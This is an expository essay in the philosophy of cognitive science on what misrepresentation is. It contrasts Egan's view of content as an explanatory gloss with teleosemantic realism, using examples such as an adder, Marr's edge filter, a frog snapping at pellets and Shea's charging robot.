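# Misrepresentation and error when content is only an explanatory gloss

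## Computing, representing and getting things wrong

Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals can do by supposing that brains contain representations, which are internal states that stand for things such as a surface, the position of a hand, or the fact that it is raining. Representations can be mistaken. When someone walking home at dusk takes a bush for a dog, on the usual account a state in her brain represents a dog where there is only a bush. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, but they disagree about what it is. Realists about content think the state is wrong regardless of why anyone describes it that way. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thinks a computational theory of the mind can explain what the brain does here without saying that any of its states stands for a dog. On her view, calling the state wrong is part of an informal description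 that theorists add for their own purposes. The dispute developed around perception, but it also bears on what kind of failure occurs when a language model makes a false statement.

### Vehicle, content and accuracy

Both sides separate a representation's vehicle from its content. Egan explains in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020) that the vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content, and that a representation has all its effects through its vehicle. A state has content if it represents things as being a certain way. It then also has an accuracy condition (Egan's term is "satisfaction condition"), which is how things must be for the representation to be correct. In a car's fuel gauge, the vehicle is the position of the needle. When the needle is at the top, the content is that the tank is full of fuel, and the accuracy condition is met only if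 the tank is full of fuel. If the tank is full of water instead, the needle still rises to the top, and the gauge misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. Robert Cummins discusses this example in the chapter *Covariance III* (1989).

Many things carry information without being able to go wrong in this way. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, mentions tree rings, which show a tree's age, and smoke, which shows that there is fire. Suppose a drought followed by late rain makes a tree lay down two rings in one year. A forester who counts them will get the age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake, because its rings have only stopped being a perfect guide to its age.

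In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that something is so if and only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. He required a probability of 1 because information could otherwise be lost along a chain of signals. If 0.9 were enough, two links could each pass the test with 0.91 while the chain as a whole fell short. The definition also rules out false information. For example, a signal can carry the information that there is fuel in the tank only if there is fuel in the tank.

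Beliefs are different, since people often believe false things. Dretske therefore took fallibility as the mark of the kind of representation that matters for minds. In a 1988 passage that Egan quotes, he wrote that "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong" helps to define the notion. The idea is that a system can meaningfully get things right only if it could have got them wrong. Tree rings are "right" about a tree's age only in the sense that they correlate with it. Egan also lists the possibility of misrepresentation among the constraints that any account of content for cognitive neuroscience has to meet.

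Dretske explained how a material thing could acquire this power by distinguishing a type of structure from its instances. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers gave that type of mark the job of carrying information about water. A blue patch that a careless mapmaker puts in a desert still means water, so it is false. Dretske thought learning could give neurons such jobs without any convention. A child whose teachers show her birds and other animals, and correct her guesses, develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. When an airplane later activates the same structure and she says "bird", she has a false belief.

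### How a physical system adds

The idea of explanation in computational theories of mind comes from much simpler machines. Addition relates numbers, and numbers are not states of any machine, so it is not obvious how a machine could add. In the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins explains that a machine can add by manipulating numerals, which are physical states of the machine that represent numbers.

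Egan describes such a device with two mappings. The first, which she calls the realization function, groups physical states into types, and these types are the vehicles. The second, an interpretation function, assigns numbers to the vehicles. The device computes addition if and only if being in the states mapped to *n* and *m* always causes it to go into the state mapped to *n* + *m*.

A small electronic circuit can add 2 and 3. The exact voltage on each wire fluctuates, so the realization function maps every voltage above some level to "high" and every voltage below a lower level to "low". Under this function, the first input is high-low and the second is high-high. These patterns are vehicles, and they have not yet been assigned numbers. The interpretation function treats them as binary numerals, assigning 2 to high-low and 3 to high-high. The physics of the circuit then drives the output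 wires to high-low-high, to which the same function assigns 5, so under this mapping the circuit has added.

One success is not enough. A circuit that multiplied its two inputs and took away 1 would also go from 2 and 3 to 5. To count as an adder the circuit has to keep step for every pair of inputs in its range. If *g* is the physical function from input states to output states and *I* is the interpretation, the requirement is that

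*I*(*g*(*a*, *b*)) = *I*(*a*) + *I*(*b*)

for all input states *a* and *b*. Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the bridge in London: the physical process is the lower span, addition is the upper one, and interpretation joins them at each end. He also points out that the labels on the buttons do not matter. Someone could mislabel the buttons or cross the wires of the display, and the states inside would still represent the numbers they represented before. To find out which, an investigator would have to look for a mapping under which the machine's behavior comes out as addition. Hence his remark that although in one sense the machine adds because it represents numbers, in a more important sense it represents numbers because it adds.

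More than one mapping may fit the same device. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir considers a gate whose output is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high. If high stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If low stands for "true", it computes AND, since its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir argues that facts outside the gate must determine which function explains a given piece of behavior, and that Egan has not yet said which facts these are. This is trivial for a circuit whose builder has chosen the code, but it is an unsolved problem for a brain.

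### Two kinds of content

A state can represent numbers or things such as edges, hands and birthdays. Egan distinguishes these two kinds of representation, and most of her view depends on the distinction.

Egan's example is reaching for an object. On a theory of motor control by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, one step in the process subtracts the location of the hand from the location of the target to get the movement required. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the target is at (5, 5), the result is (3, 4). The mathematical content of a system's input and output states is the arguments and values of the function it computes, which here are two vectors and their difference. The cognitive content is the worldly objects or properties that the states are said to represent, which here are where the hand is, where the target is, and how far the hand has to go. Egan notes that a mariner could perform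 the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, given the distance and bearing of both the treasure and his ship from his home port. The mathematical content would be of the same kind, but the cognitive content would concern the ship and the treasure instead of the hand and the target.

Egan holds that only the mathematical description belongs to what she calls the theory proper. The theory proper comprises the function computed, the algorithm that computes it, the vehicles and the processes that operate on them, and what she calls the ecological component. This last part is a set of facts about how internal states correlate with things in the organism's normal environment, for example that a certain pattern of neural activity regularly occurs when the hand is in a certain place. These facts are needed to understand why subtracting vectors helps someone pick up a cup, and Egan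 holds that the explanation is complete once they are included.

Everything that mentions cognitive content belongs to an intentional gloss, where "intentional" has the philosopher's sense of being about something. Egan told a reader of her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, that by "gloss" she just means an informal characterization. A gloss has to respect the correlations in the ecological component, but more than one content fits those correlations. The theorist chooses among them based on the capacity under study and what an audience will find easy to follow. For Egan, whether a frog's visual state represents a fly or a small dark moving thing is such a choice.

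The ecological component and the gloss are easy to confuse because both mention cups and hands, but the correlations in the ecological component have no accuracy conditions. Suppose a state usually occurs when the hand is on the left. This is a statistical claim, and a single occurrence with the hand on the right does not make the state false. The state is false on that occasion if we also say that it represents the hand as being on the left. Error about the world therefore depends on attributing content to the state, which Egan places outside the theory proper.

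It is less clear how seriously to take mathematical content. In 2014 Egan wrote that computational states have their mathematical contents essentially. In a more recent reply to a critic, *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she says that representing numbers is a trivial consequence of describing a system as computing a function, and that the real aim is to capture the system's causal organization. The philosopher Nico Orlandi, reviewing her book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), wonders whether mathematical content should be called content at all. Orlandi mentions Egan's own comparison with measurement, in which a scale maps a weight of seven grams to the number seven, but the weight is not *about* the number. The doubt seems fair, but mathematical content does provide one standard of correctness, because the sum of 2 and 3 is 5, not 6.

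### The cat and the rat

Egan's division would be unnecessary if some natural relation between brain and world fixed the cognitive content of each state by itself. Many philosophers have looked for a relation that does this without already involving meaning or interpretation, since otherwise they would be explaining content in terms of content. Causation looks like the obvious candidate. On the crudest causal theory, an internal state S means *cat* if and only if cats cause it.

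Suppose that a large rat runs past on a dark night and sets off S. Intuitively, the brain has misrepresented a rat as a cat. But the rat is now among the causes of S. If whatever causes S belongs to its content, then S means *cat or large rat in the dark*, which is true of the rat, so the brain has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a set of alternatives joined by "or". Cummins argues in the chapter *Covariance II* that any reason such a theorist has for calling the case an error is a better reason for thinking that the theorist misdescribed the content.

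A defender may answer that cats set off S reliably and rats only occasionally. Cummins replies that if the dark night is described in enough detail, the rat also sets off S reliably in those conditions. He adds that some mistakes are systematic: if a man always takes shrews for mice, shrews cause his "mouse" state every time, even though he is always wrong.

Dretske appealed to learning to get round this problem. On his account, only cats set off S during training, that period fixes the content of S, and rats that set it off afterwards cause errors. Cummins objects that there may be no such period, since creatures seem to learn without ever becoming perfect, and that the proposal does not cover innate representations. He also argues that if a rat had come by on a dark night during training, it would presumably have set off S, in which case S was never a perfect sign of cats.

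Fodor tried a different repair. Rats set off S only because they look like cats in the dark, so if cats did not set off S, rats would not either. But cats would still set off S if rats did not. Fodor concludes that S means *cat* because the link from rats depends on the link from cats, but not the reverse. Cummins replies, using mice and shrews, that this asymmetry comes from treating the two halves of the claim differently. The link between cats and S could break because catlike looks no longer set off S, in which case rats would not set it off either, as Fodor needs. It could also break because cats no longer look like cats, perhaps after a disfiguring disease, in which case rats in the dark would still set off S. Fodor's argument uses the first kind of break for cats and the second kind for rats. Cummins admits that he has no decisive objection to a definition that simply stipulates this,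 but he argues that it would no longer explain why the content is *cat*.

Another difficulty remains even if rats never appear. When a cat causes S, light bounces off the cat, a catlike pattern forms on the retina, and signals travel inward. Each link in this chain is a cause of S, and Egan observes that nothing in the causal relation alone favors the cat over the pattern on the retina. Dretske's own definition of information has the same consequence. The sound of a doorbell carries the information both that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button.

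This is why determinate content has to come before error. On the dark night, S has at least three candidate contents. It is wrong if it means *cat*, but right if it means *cat or large rat in the dark* or *catlike pattern on the retina*, since that pattern is present. If a theory doesn't determine which of the three S means, it doesn't determine whether a mistake occurred. Egan calls the connection constitutive, since without a definite accuracy condition it makes no sense to say that a state has occurred when its condition was not met. Strictly, the content needs to be definite only enough to settle whether the state is accurate in the case at hand. *Cat* and *undetached part of a cat* are different contents, but both are false of a rat. Causal theories have a problem because the candidate contents they leave open differ in accuracy in exactly the cases that look like mistakes.

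People who try to interpret the internal states of neural networks have met the same obstacle. In the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker points out that people can think about Santa Claus, although no brain state can correlate with someone who does not exist.

### A correct sum and a wrong count

Suppose the adder is in a museum with two doors. A light beam crosses each doorway, a counter registers each time someone breaks the beam, and the adder totals the two counts. Two people come in through the north door and three through the south door, and a small child also crawls in under the south beam. The adder receives 2 and 3 and produces 5, but six people are inside.

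A technician who tested every part would find nothing to repair. Each counter registered every break in its beam, and 5 is the correct value of the function for those arguments, so the mathematical content does not explain the mistake. Correlation does not explain it either, since the output matches the number of broken beams perfectly and would be correct if taken to represent that number. The total is wrong only as a count of people. In the museum it is a count of people because the staff bought the device to tell them how many visitors are in the building. Nobody bought the brain or installed it for a purpose, yet brains seem to misrepresent the world while computing the same function as always. Either something about the organism and its history makes its states represent things like cats and cups, so that they can be wrong about them, or the standard of correctness comes from the people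 trying to explain the organism.

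## The deflationary account: error as failure at a task

In the museum, the staff's purpose made 5 a wrong answer. For Egan, theorists play a similar part in settling when a brain has gone wrong, but they cannot call just anything a mistake. In the 2014 paper, Egan takes the standard from a task that people could describe before anyone had a theory of it, such as picking up a cup or seeing "what is where", as the vision scientist David Marr put it. Theorists assume from the start that people and animals usually succeed at these tasks. They try to explain that success, and they count departures from it as errors.

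The theorist first finds the mathematical function that the system computes, then adds the facts about the environment that explain why computing it is usually enough for the task. Next, she describes the system's states as representing things that matter to the task. She can classify each occurrence of a state as accurate or mistaken only after giving this description.

### One row of light, two scenes

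Egan's main example is a filter in Marr's theory of early vision. The filter takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes how it changes across the image, using a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and the Laplacian part responds to sharp changes in intensity.

A version with a single row of points and no blurring is enough to show how it works. Suppose that the intensities along the row are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. For each point with a neighbor on both sides, the filter adds the two neighbors and subtracts twice the point itself, which amounts to applying the weights (1, −2, 1):

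- second point: 10 − 20 + 10 = 0
- third point: 10 − 20 + 50 = 40
- fourth point: 10 − 100 + 50 = −40
- fifth point: 50 − 100 + 50 = 0

The output changes sign between the third and fourth points, where the intensity jumps from 10 to 50. Marr calls such a place a zero-crossing, and in his theory the visual system uses zero-crossings to build a structure called EDGE. Egan writes the name in capitals to refer to the vehicle, whatever content anyone gives it.

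None of this arithmetic is about objects. Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, and that hearing may well use a filter of the same kind. To explain why the filter helps an animal see, the theorist has to add a fact about our world. When sharp changes in intensity appear at several degrees of blur at once, they usually come from something physical in the scene, such as the boundary of an object. The theorist may then say that EDGE represents edges. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), Egan calls this shorthand for the correlations between the structure and the scene. She observes that Marr could have called the structure "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17", but "EDGE" reminds readers of its role in vision.

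Two scenes can produce this row of intensities. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what fraction the surface reflects. Suppose a dark card that reflects 10% of the light covers the left half of a sheet of paper that reflects 50%. If 100 units of light fall on each half, the intensities are 10 on the left and 50 on the right. Now suppose a shadow replaces the card, so that only 20 units reach the left half. The paper reflects half of them, and the intensities are again 10 and 50. The filter receives the same row and produces the same output, and EDGE occurs in the same place. If EDGE represents the boundary of an object, it is accurate in the scene with the card but mistaken in the one with the shadow.

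In Egan's own example, someone in low light takes a shadow for an object boundary. The filter has computed its usual function correctly, but the result does not serve the task in this scene. This is a failure of fit, which is a different kind of failure from a malfunction or a miscalculation.

The verdict of error depends on reading "edge" narrowly. In Marr's theory, EDGE can stand for a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance, and a shadow's border is a change in illumination. This is why the philosopher Mohan Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, his comments on Egan's paper, asks in an aside, "don't shadows have edges in our world?" On this wider reading, the response to the shadow is not a mistake. Egan adds that if the causes of a structure are too varied, a theorist may prefer to say that it represents only a discontinuity in the image. Both scenes have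 such a discontinuity. The response to the shadow is therefore a mistake under the narrow description but accurate under the other two.

### The Ames room

An Ames room looks rectangular from one viewing point, although one of its back corners is much farther away than the other. A visitor who looks in from that point misjudges the space, even though her visual system is doing what it does in any other room. Egan treats this case like the shadow case. In an abnormal situation, computing the usual function may not be enough to see what is where.

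Egan also considers someone whose normal environment is the Ames room. If these states did not help her to see what was where, theorists might give them no cognitive content, and then they could not be false. A lifelong resident might therefore make no mistake, even with the same light on her retina and the same states in her brain as a visitor who does.

On Egan's account, theorists assign content to explain how a system manages a task, and in the resident's case they have no success to explain. Mistakes on this view require a background of success, so the resident is no longer wrong, which may seem strange. Anyone who thinks a creature could be wrong about its surroundings all its life will count this against the account.

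### Visua and Twin Visua

Egan imagines two mechanisms that are physical duplicates, Visua on Earth and Twin Visua on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently. Visua computes the depth of nearby surfaces from the disparity between points in the retinal images. Its states correlate with edges, and the theorist who studies it describes it as representing edges. Twin Visua computes the same functions by the same algorithms, but its states correlate with shadows, and keeping track of shadows helps organisms on Twin Earth to see what is where.

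Suppose that a shadow triggers the same state on each planet. Visua is then mistaken under the content *edge*, while Twin Visua is correct under the content *shadow*. Two physically identical mechanisms can therefore go through the same steps in response to the same kind of thing, even though only one of them errs.

Many realists would accept this much, because they too think that what a state represents depends on its environment. Egan's story goes further. The theorist has written a popular textbook on edge detection, and an editor at MIT Press asks for an edition to sell on both planets. Visua does not track shadows and Twin Visua does not track edges, so neither word fits both. The theorist invents a more general property, "edgedow", which covers edges and shadows alike. The new edition sells badly on Earth, where readers dislike the vocabulary and need an appendix to explain how detecting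 edgedows helps anyone there to see. The editor drops her original plan for an intergalactic edition, which would have specified what the mechanism represents in any environment.

Egan concludes that *edgedow* is no less scientifically respectable than *edge*. Earthlings just find *edge* easier to use. She does not state the consequence for error, but it follows directly. A shadow is an edgedow, so Visua's response to the shadow is accurate in the new edition. The same response was a mistake in the first edition, although nothing about Visua or its surroundings has changed.

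In the 2025 book, Egan compares contents to temperature scales. Different contents can pick out the same state in two twins, much as 212 in Fahrenheit and 100 in Celsius pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) quotes the passage and objects that the two numbers denote one property, whereas the contents in Egan's example concern different things, water and a chemically different liquid that resembles it. The objection is stronger when we consider error. If a kettle is at 90 °C, readings of 100 °C and 212 °F are both wrong. Readings that convert into each other are always right or wrong together, but *edge* can be right when *shadow* is wrong. The analogy may show how two contents can pick out one state, but it doesn't help explain accuracy.

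A comparison that Orlandi uses against Egan fits better. An aneroid barometer, which responds to air pressure, can also serve as an altimeter. When a storm lowers the pressure, the needle moves, and the instrument is right as a barometer but wrong as an altimeter, because it shows a gain in altitude that hasn't happened. Orlandi argues that a state should be classed by what it stands for, and is meant to stand for, in the system that contains it. For an instrument, the maker or the user has settled this. Egan would have to reply that no fact about Visua settles it finely enough to allow *edge* and exclude *edgedow*.

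### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing it sees. In a pond this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be an air-gun pellet. It seems natural to say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly. Egan observes that anyone who says this has already assumed that the frog's internal state does not represent pellets.

In the frog's normal environment, the state correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things, so these could each serve as its content. Replying to a reader of her *Brains Blog* précis, Egan matched each content with something a theorist might want to explain. *Fly* suits an account of the frog's place in its ecological niche, *frog food* suits one of how the process helps the frog survive, and *small dark moving thing* suits one of how the prey-catching mechanism works.

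Snapping at the pellet is a mistake under *fly* or *frog food*, but not under *small dark moving thing*, because the pellet is small and dark and it moves. A frog that swallows a nutritious beetle has made a mistake under *fly* but not under *frog food*, and the reverse is true of a frog that swallows a poisonous fly.

Philosophers who think that a state's biological function fixes its content have defended all three. Egan thinks it "something of a fool's errand" to look for the single correct one. If she is right, an ecologist and a neuroscientist who watch the same frog can agree on everything that happened in the tank and still disagree about whether the frog made a mistake.

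Orlandi objects that our inability to specify exactly what an animal's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. The first point is fair, since a question can have an answer that nobody has found. But Egan's case is stronger than Orlandi suggests, because Egan claims that the candidate contents remain even when all the correlations are known. On the second point, Egan does not think that content depends entirely on interests.

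### What the facts fix and what interests choose

In *Explaining representation*, a reply to Matthen, Egan (2014) says that external factors partly determine cognitive content, and that the task and various pragmatic factors determine the rest. The external factors rule out many interpretations. For example, to interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones index, a theorist would have to show that they follow the ups and downs of the market. Barring a miracle, Egan notes, they would do so only if they were causally connected to it.

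Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that content is too deeply involved in neuroscience for Egan to keep it out of the theory. The brain is full of signals, and researchers find the vehicles among them by looking for activity that correlates with something, such as the onset of a cue. They provisionally take the activity to represent that thing, then revise both the vehicle and the content. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue is an "objective determinant" of content, not the content itself. The relation between the activity and the cue belongs to the theory, and the provisional content is a placeholder that helps researchers find the mechanism. This answer seems right about error, since correlations have no accuracy conditions.

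Success is also a matter of fact once someone has said what the task is. Who is explaining the behavior makes no difference to whether the frog got any nourishment from what it swallowed or whether a hand closed on a cup.

The theorist's interests influence which of the correlated things she names as the content. In *Content is pragmatic*, a discussion of a book by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Egan (2020) accepts that the frog's state has objective relations to flies, to nutritious flying objects and to small dark moving things, but she objects that there are too many of these relations. A theorist may prefer the one that gives the simplest explanation of how the frog feeds, but Egan argues that the preference for simple explanations is ours and does not mark a difference in the world.

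The theorist chooses the content, but once she has settled on *fly*, whether a fly was there is a question of fact, so the verdict is not arbitrary. Similarly, a speaker who calls someone tall for a jockey chooses the comparison but not the person's height. *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, quotes a passage from Egan's 2025 book that makes this division explicit. Egan writes that the sciences of the mind describe a sense in which a subject's activity is "directed at" parts of the world. This directedness is causal and has no correctness conditions. Theorists get those by adding an intentional gloss to the causal account. The frog's behavior is directed at things in its pond whatever anyone says about it, but the frog is right or wrong about them only relative to a gloss.

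### How the theory proper explains failure

Egan holds that the theory proper is enough to explain a system's success at its task. In both the 2018 chapter and the 2020 paper, she adds "and occasional failure" in parentheses. She does not explain a failure in detail, but her examples make it easy to do so.

Cells in the frog's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and when they fire, the tongue shoots out. In the pond, most such things are nutritious, so a frog with this mechanism gets fed. In the laboratory, the pellet is also small, dark and moving, so the cells fire and the frog swallows it, but it gets no nourishment. This explanation of why the frog stays hungry doesn't mention what any of its states represent. The same kind of explanation works for the shadow on the paper. It reduces the light on one side by the same proportion as the dark card did, the filter computes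 its function, and EDGE occurs where there is no object boundary.

Egan has a further reason for explaining failure in this way. Failures of fit happen mostly in unusual surroundings. The description of the function, the algorithm and the vehicles holds in any surroundings, so theorists can use it to predict what the mechanism will do even where, in Egan's words, it would "fail miserably" at its task. Contents such as *edge* and *fly* suit the normal environment. In the reply to Mace and Roskies, Egan says that theorists want theories that hold even where a particular gloss would not apply. This seems the best argument for her division, because an explanation of failure has to work under abnormal conditions, and a description made for normal conditions is unlikely to do so.

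Egan still thinks that people need the gloss, because they began by asking how we see what is where, or why the frog was fooled, and the causal account contains none of those words. So she does not follow the linguist Noam Chomsky, who would keep talk of mistakes out of the science altogether. She says that a theorist who sorts a mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes connects the causal processes with the capacity as we ordinarily think of it.

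Matthen thinks this leaves something out. He imagines a lighting effect that looks just like a sphere. The visual system processes it as it would a real sphere, so an analysis of the processing cannot show that one of the two cases is an error. Egan agrees. But people cup their hands when they reach for it, and if they see it on a slope they expect it to roll. Matthen explains these responses by saying that people take it to be a sphere. If the responses are innate, he argues, then the content has a basis in the visual system and is more than a gloss added from outside.

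A deflationist could answer that spheres normally cause a state that also makes the hand cup, so the theory can explain the cupped hand by citing that state and its usual cause. This works for the hand's movement but less well for the expectation that something will roll, because that expectation already seems to be about something and capable of being false. Egan would have to treat the expectation as she treats beliefs in her 2025 book, where, as Orlandi reports, the content of a belief is also a gloss, which people use to pick out the causes of behavior.

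### Three statements of the view

Egan has explained misrepresentation in three ways, and they do not always count the same cases as errors. In 2014, Egan wrote that we attribute misrepresentation to a device when it does its usual mathematical task but fails at the cognitive task. In 2020, Egan wrote that if a theorist has assigned the content *fly* to a state, the system misrepresents when it enters that state and no fly is present. In the précis of the 2025 book, Egan counts a run as accurate when the state's normal stimulus conditions cause it, and as a mistake otherwise.

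All three make the pellet a mistake under the gloss *fly*, because the frog gets no food, no fly is there, and a pellet is not the state's normal cause. Other cases are mistakes on some of the three but not on others.

| What happens, under the gloss *fly* | Failure at feeding (2014) | No fly there (2020) | Abnormal cause (précis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog swallows a pellet | mistake | mistake | mistake |
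| The frog swallows a nutritious beetle | no mistake | mistake | depends on what is normal |
| The frog sees a fly, but its tongue slips | mistake | no mistake | no mistake |
| An electrode sets off the state just as a fly arrives, and the frog catches it | no mistake | no mistake | mistake |

Failure at the task is too broad a test for misrepresentation. When the frog's tongue slips, the frog goes hungry, but its visual state was not wrong about the fly. The test also counts cases as errors when no state has occurred that could be false. Suppose the card and the paper it lies on both reflect 50% of the light. Every value in the row is then 50, the filter's output is 0 everywhere, and EDGE does not occur. The viewer has failed to see what is where, but she has not taken anything for an edge. A defender could narrow the frog's task from feeding to detecting flies. The test would then agree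 with the 2020 statement about the beetle and the slip of the tongue, but only because the defender had put the content *fly* into the description of the task.

The appeal to normal causes doesn't settle whether the frog is mistaken about the beetle, because the answer depends on how the theorist describes the normal cause. If the normal cause is flies, the beetle is abnormal and the frog has made a mistake. If it is small dark moving things, the beetle is normal, but so is the pellet. If it is whatever commonly sets off the state in that pond, the answer depends on how many beetles live there. The theorist has to choose a description before she can apply the test, and choosing it amounts to choosing the content. An abnormal cause also doesn't guarantee error, since the state an electrode produces is accurate if a fly happens to be there.

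The 2020 statement is therefore the most defensible. The theorist assigns a content, and the state misrepresents whenever it occurs and its accuracy condition is not met. This statement needs one small repair. The content has to be something like *fly there, now*, the form Orlandi uses for the contents of a toad's states, because otherwise a fly on the far side of the pond would make a toad's snap at a pellet accurate. The 2018 chapter supports this reading, because Egan says there that a state's content must be specified before its occurrences can be sorted into accurate ones and misrepresentations.

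On this reading the task still supplies the standard, but indirectly. The theorist assigns as content a condition that normally holds when the state occurs and that helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. A run is a mistake if the condition is missing, even if the run turns out well. The frog that eats the beetle has misrepresented it as a fly, although the frog is as well fed as any other. This is a drawback, but a small one, because people also sometimes benefit from their mistakes. A theorist interested in the frog's nutrition can assign the content *frog food* instead, and then the frog has not misrepresented the beetle.

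Separating failure at a task from misrepresentation also avoids a circularity. Egan says that theorists look to an organism's characteristic patterns of error when they decide what its states represent. If there were no errors until someone had assigned a content, errors could not be evidence for assigning it. In her example, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel examined where a Tunisian desert ant's foraging succeeded and where it failed, and concluded that the ant has an internal representation of its own position. Suppose someone picks up such an ant on its way home and puts it down a few meters to one side, and it then walks to a spot a few meters to one side of its nest. Anyone can see that it has failed to get home, whatever its states represent. Gallistel can make the further claim that one of those states was false about where the ant was only after deciding that the state represents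 the ant's position.

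## The realist account: error as a fact about the system

Realists about content think the ants' states already represented position because of what such states did for earlier ants, and that the displaced ant's state was false as soon as someone put the ant down in the wrong place. On their view, Gallistel discovered these facts rather than deciding them, much as a physiologist discovers what kidneys are for. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) quotes one tenet of realism, that content "is not simply derived from our own interpretive activities".

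### Function without an interpreter

A healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping, which is part of the reason hearts exist now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because the disease does not change that history. It would be failing to perform its function even if nobody had ever studied hearts. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that try to explain false representations in the same way.

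Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from Larry Wright's 1973 definition of function: an effect is a function of a thing if the thing produces the effect and is there because it does. This definition covers too much. A leaky gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who gets close enough to fix it, and poisoning people would then be a function of the leak. Shea therefore accepts only three kinds of history: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the survival of an individual organism.

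Hearts have functions but do not represent anything. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, got from function to content by looking at the creature or mechanism that uses a signal. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the bees that watch fly in a direction and for a distance that match the dance, without having to understand it. In the past, such flights fed the hive when there was nectar at the matching place, so for Millikan the dance represents nectar at that place. If a gardener has since cut the flowers, the dance is false. It has failed to get bees to nectar, which is what natural selection favored such dances for doing, even though no bee has malfunctioned.

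This standard can differ from what usually happens. Many prey animals dart away from noises, most of which are harmless. Suppose a predator makes one noise in twenty. Only the flights from real predators helped the animal's ancestors survive, so on a teleosemantic account its alarm represents a predator and is false nineteen times out of twenty. If a state's usual cause fixed its content, the alarm would instead represent something harmless. Egan's test of normal causes has trouble with this case because the alarm's normal cause is a harmless noise.

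Realists can apply the same reasoning to the lifelong resident of the Ames room. If her visual states have the functions they acquired while her ancestors lived in ordinary surroundings, she can be wrong about her room all her life. Shea's version supports this conclusion less firmly, since the resident's own learning might give those states new functions.

### A robot that stops two meters short

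For Shea, a theory of content has to show why correct representation explains successful behavior and misrepresentation explains failure. This would be circular if success just meant acting on correct representations, so he defines success without mentioning representation. A system has what he calls a task function when it meets two conditions. It produces some outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and one of the three kinds of history helps to explain why it does so. (He also allows for outcomes that a designer intended.)

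His example is a simple device that moves along a line. To put numbers on it, suppose that a robot's charging point is 10 meters from one end of the line. An internal register *r* rises with the robot's distance from that end. Another register, *t*, changes at random until the robot happens to reach the charger, and then stays fixed, in this case at 10. The robot computes

δ = *t* − *r*

and drives its wheels until δ is 0. At 4 meters, δ is 6 and the robot goes forward. If someone pushes it to 13 meters, δ is −3 and it comes back. Reaching the charger is now a task function, because the robot gets there from anywhere on the line and does so because it recharged there before. The correlations that explain how it gets there settle what the states represent: *r* represents where the robot is, *t* where the charger is, and δ how far the robot still has to go.

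Suppose that electrical noise adds 2 to *r*. When the robot is at 8 meters, *r* is 10 and δ is 0, so the robot stops 2 meters short and its battery runs down. On Shea's account, the robot fails because *r* misrepresents its position. The subtraction is correct, but δ is also false because it represents the robot as having arrived.

The robot can also fail when every part works. Suppose there is no noise, but someone moves the charger to 12 meters. The robot stops at 10 as usual, and *t* is false. Shea holds that a system can misrepresent when all its internal processing works as it should, provided that the environment differs from the one in which the behavior became established. Egan would describe the robot's error as a failure of fit, but on the realist account it is also a false representation, no matter who describes the robot or for what purpose.

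History is essential to this result. Shea imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a duplicate of the device by chance. Before it has ever recharged, some random event changes *t* from 10 to 8. Has it gone wrong, or does it just have a new destination? Nothing about the duplicate settles the matter. Once it has recharged at 10 a few times, the same change counts as a failure. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that an exact duplicate of a representing system could represent nothing. Shea replies that until some outcomes count as successes there is nothing for its contents to explain, and that on his account the gap is short, because recent learning is enough. (This is also why one can ask whether a trained language model meets his conditions.)

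Shea also argues that errors spread in a predictable direction. If a visual system computes an object's motion partly from the colors of small patches, an early mistake about color will probably cause a later mistake about motion. If processing runs only forward, a mistake about motion will not cause one about color. Likewise, in the robot, a fault in *r* makes δ wrong, but a fault in the subtraction does not affect *r*. This pattern is good evidence that the system contains real vehicles, but it does not count against Egan, who also believes in them and can predict which ones a fault will change.

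In *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, Robert Rupert (2021) doubts that cognitive scientists aim to explain success and failure. He thinks they explain why behavior differs from chance. For example, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture, which is neither a success nor a failure. Similarly, meteorologists explain hurricanes without treating their badness as part of what needs explaining.

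Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply*, answers that "success" in his sense need not be good, since correct representations can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart. He grants that much research is not explicitly about success, but he insists that misrepresentation explains things going wrong later, as when delusions disrupt a patient's life. The reply shows that a theory may explain some failures by citing false representations, but not that a scientist has to classify them as failures to explain them, which is all Egan needs to keep the classification in the gloss.

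### Egan's review and Shea's reply

Egan accepts most of the facts Shea appeals to, but she denies that they determine a single content. She thinks that even if they did, that content would play no explanatory role.

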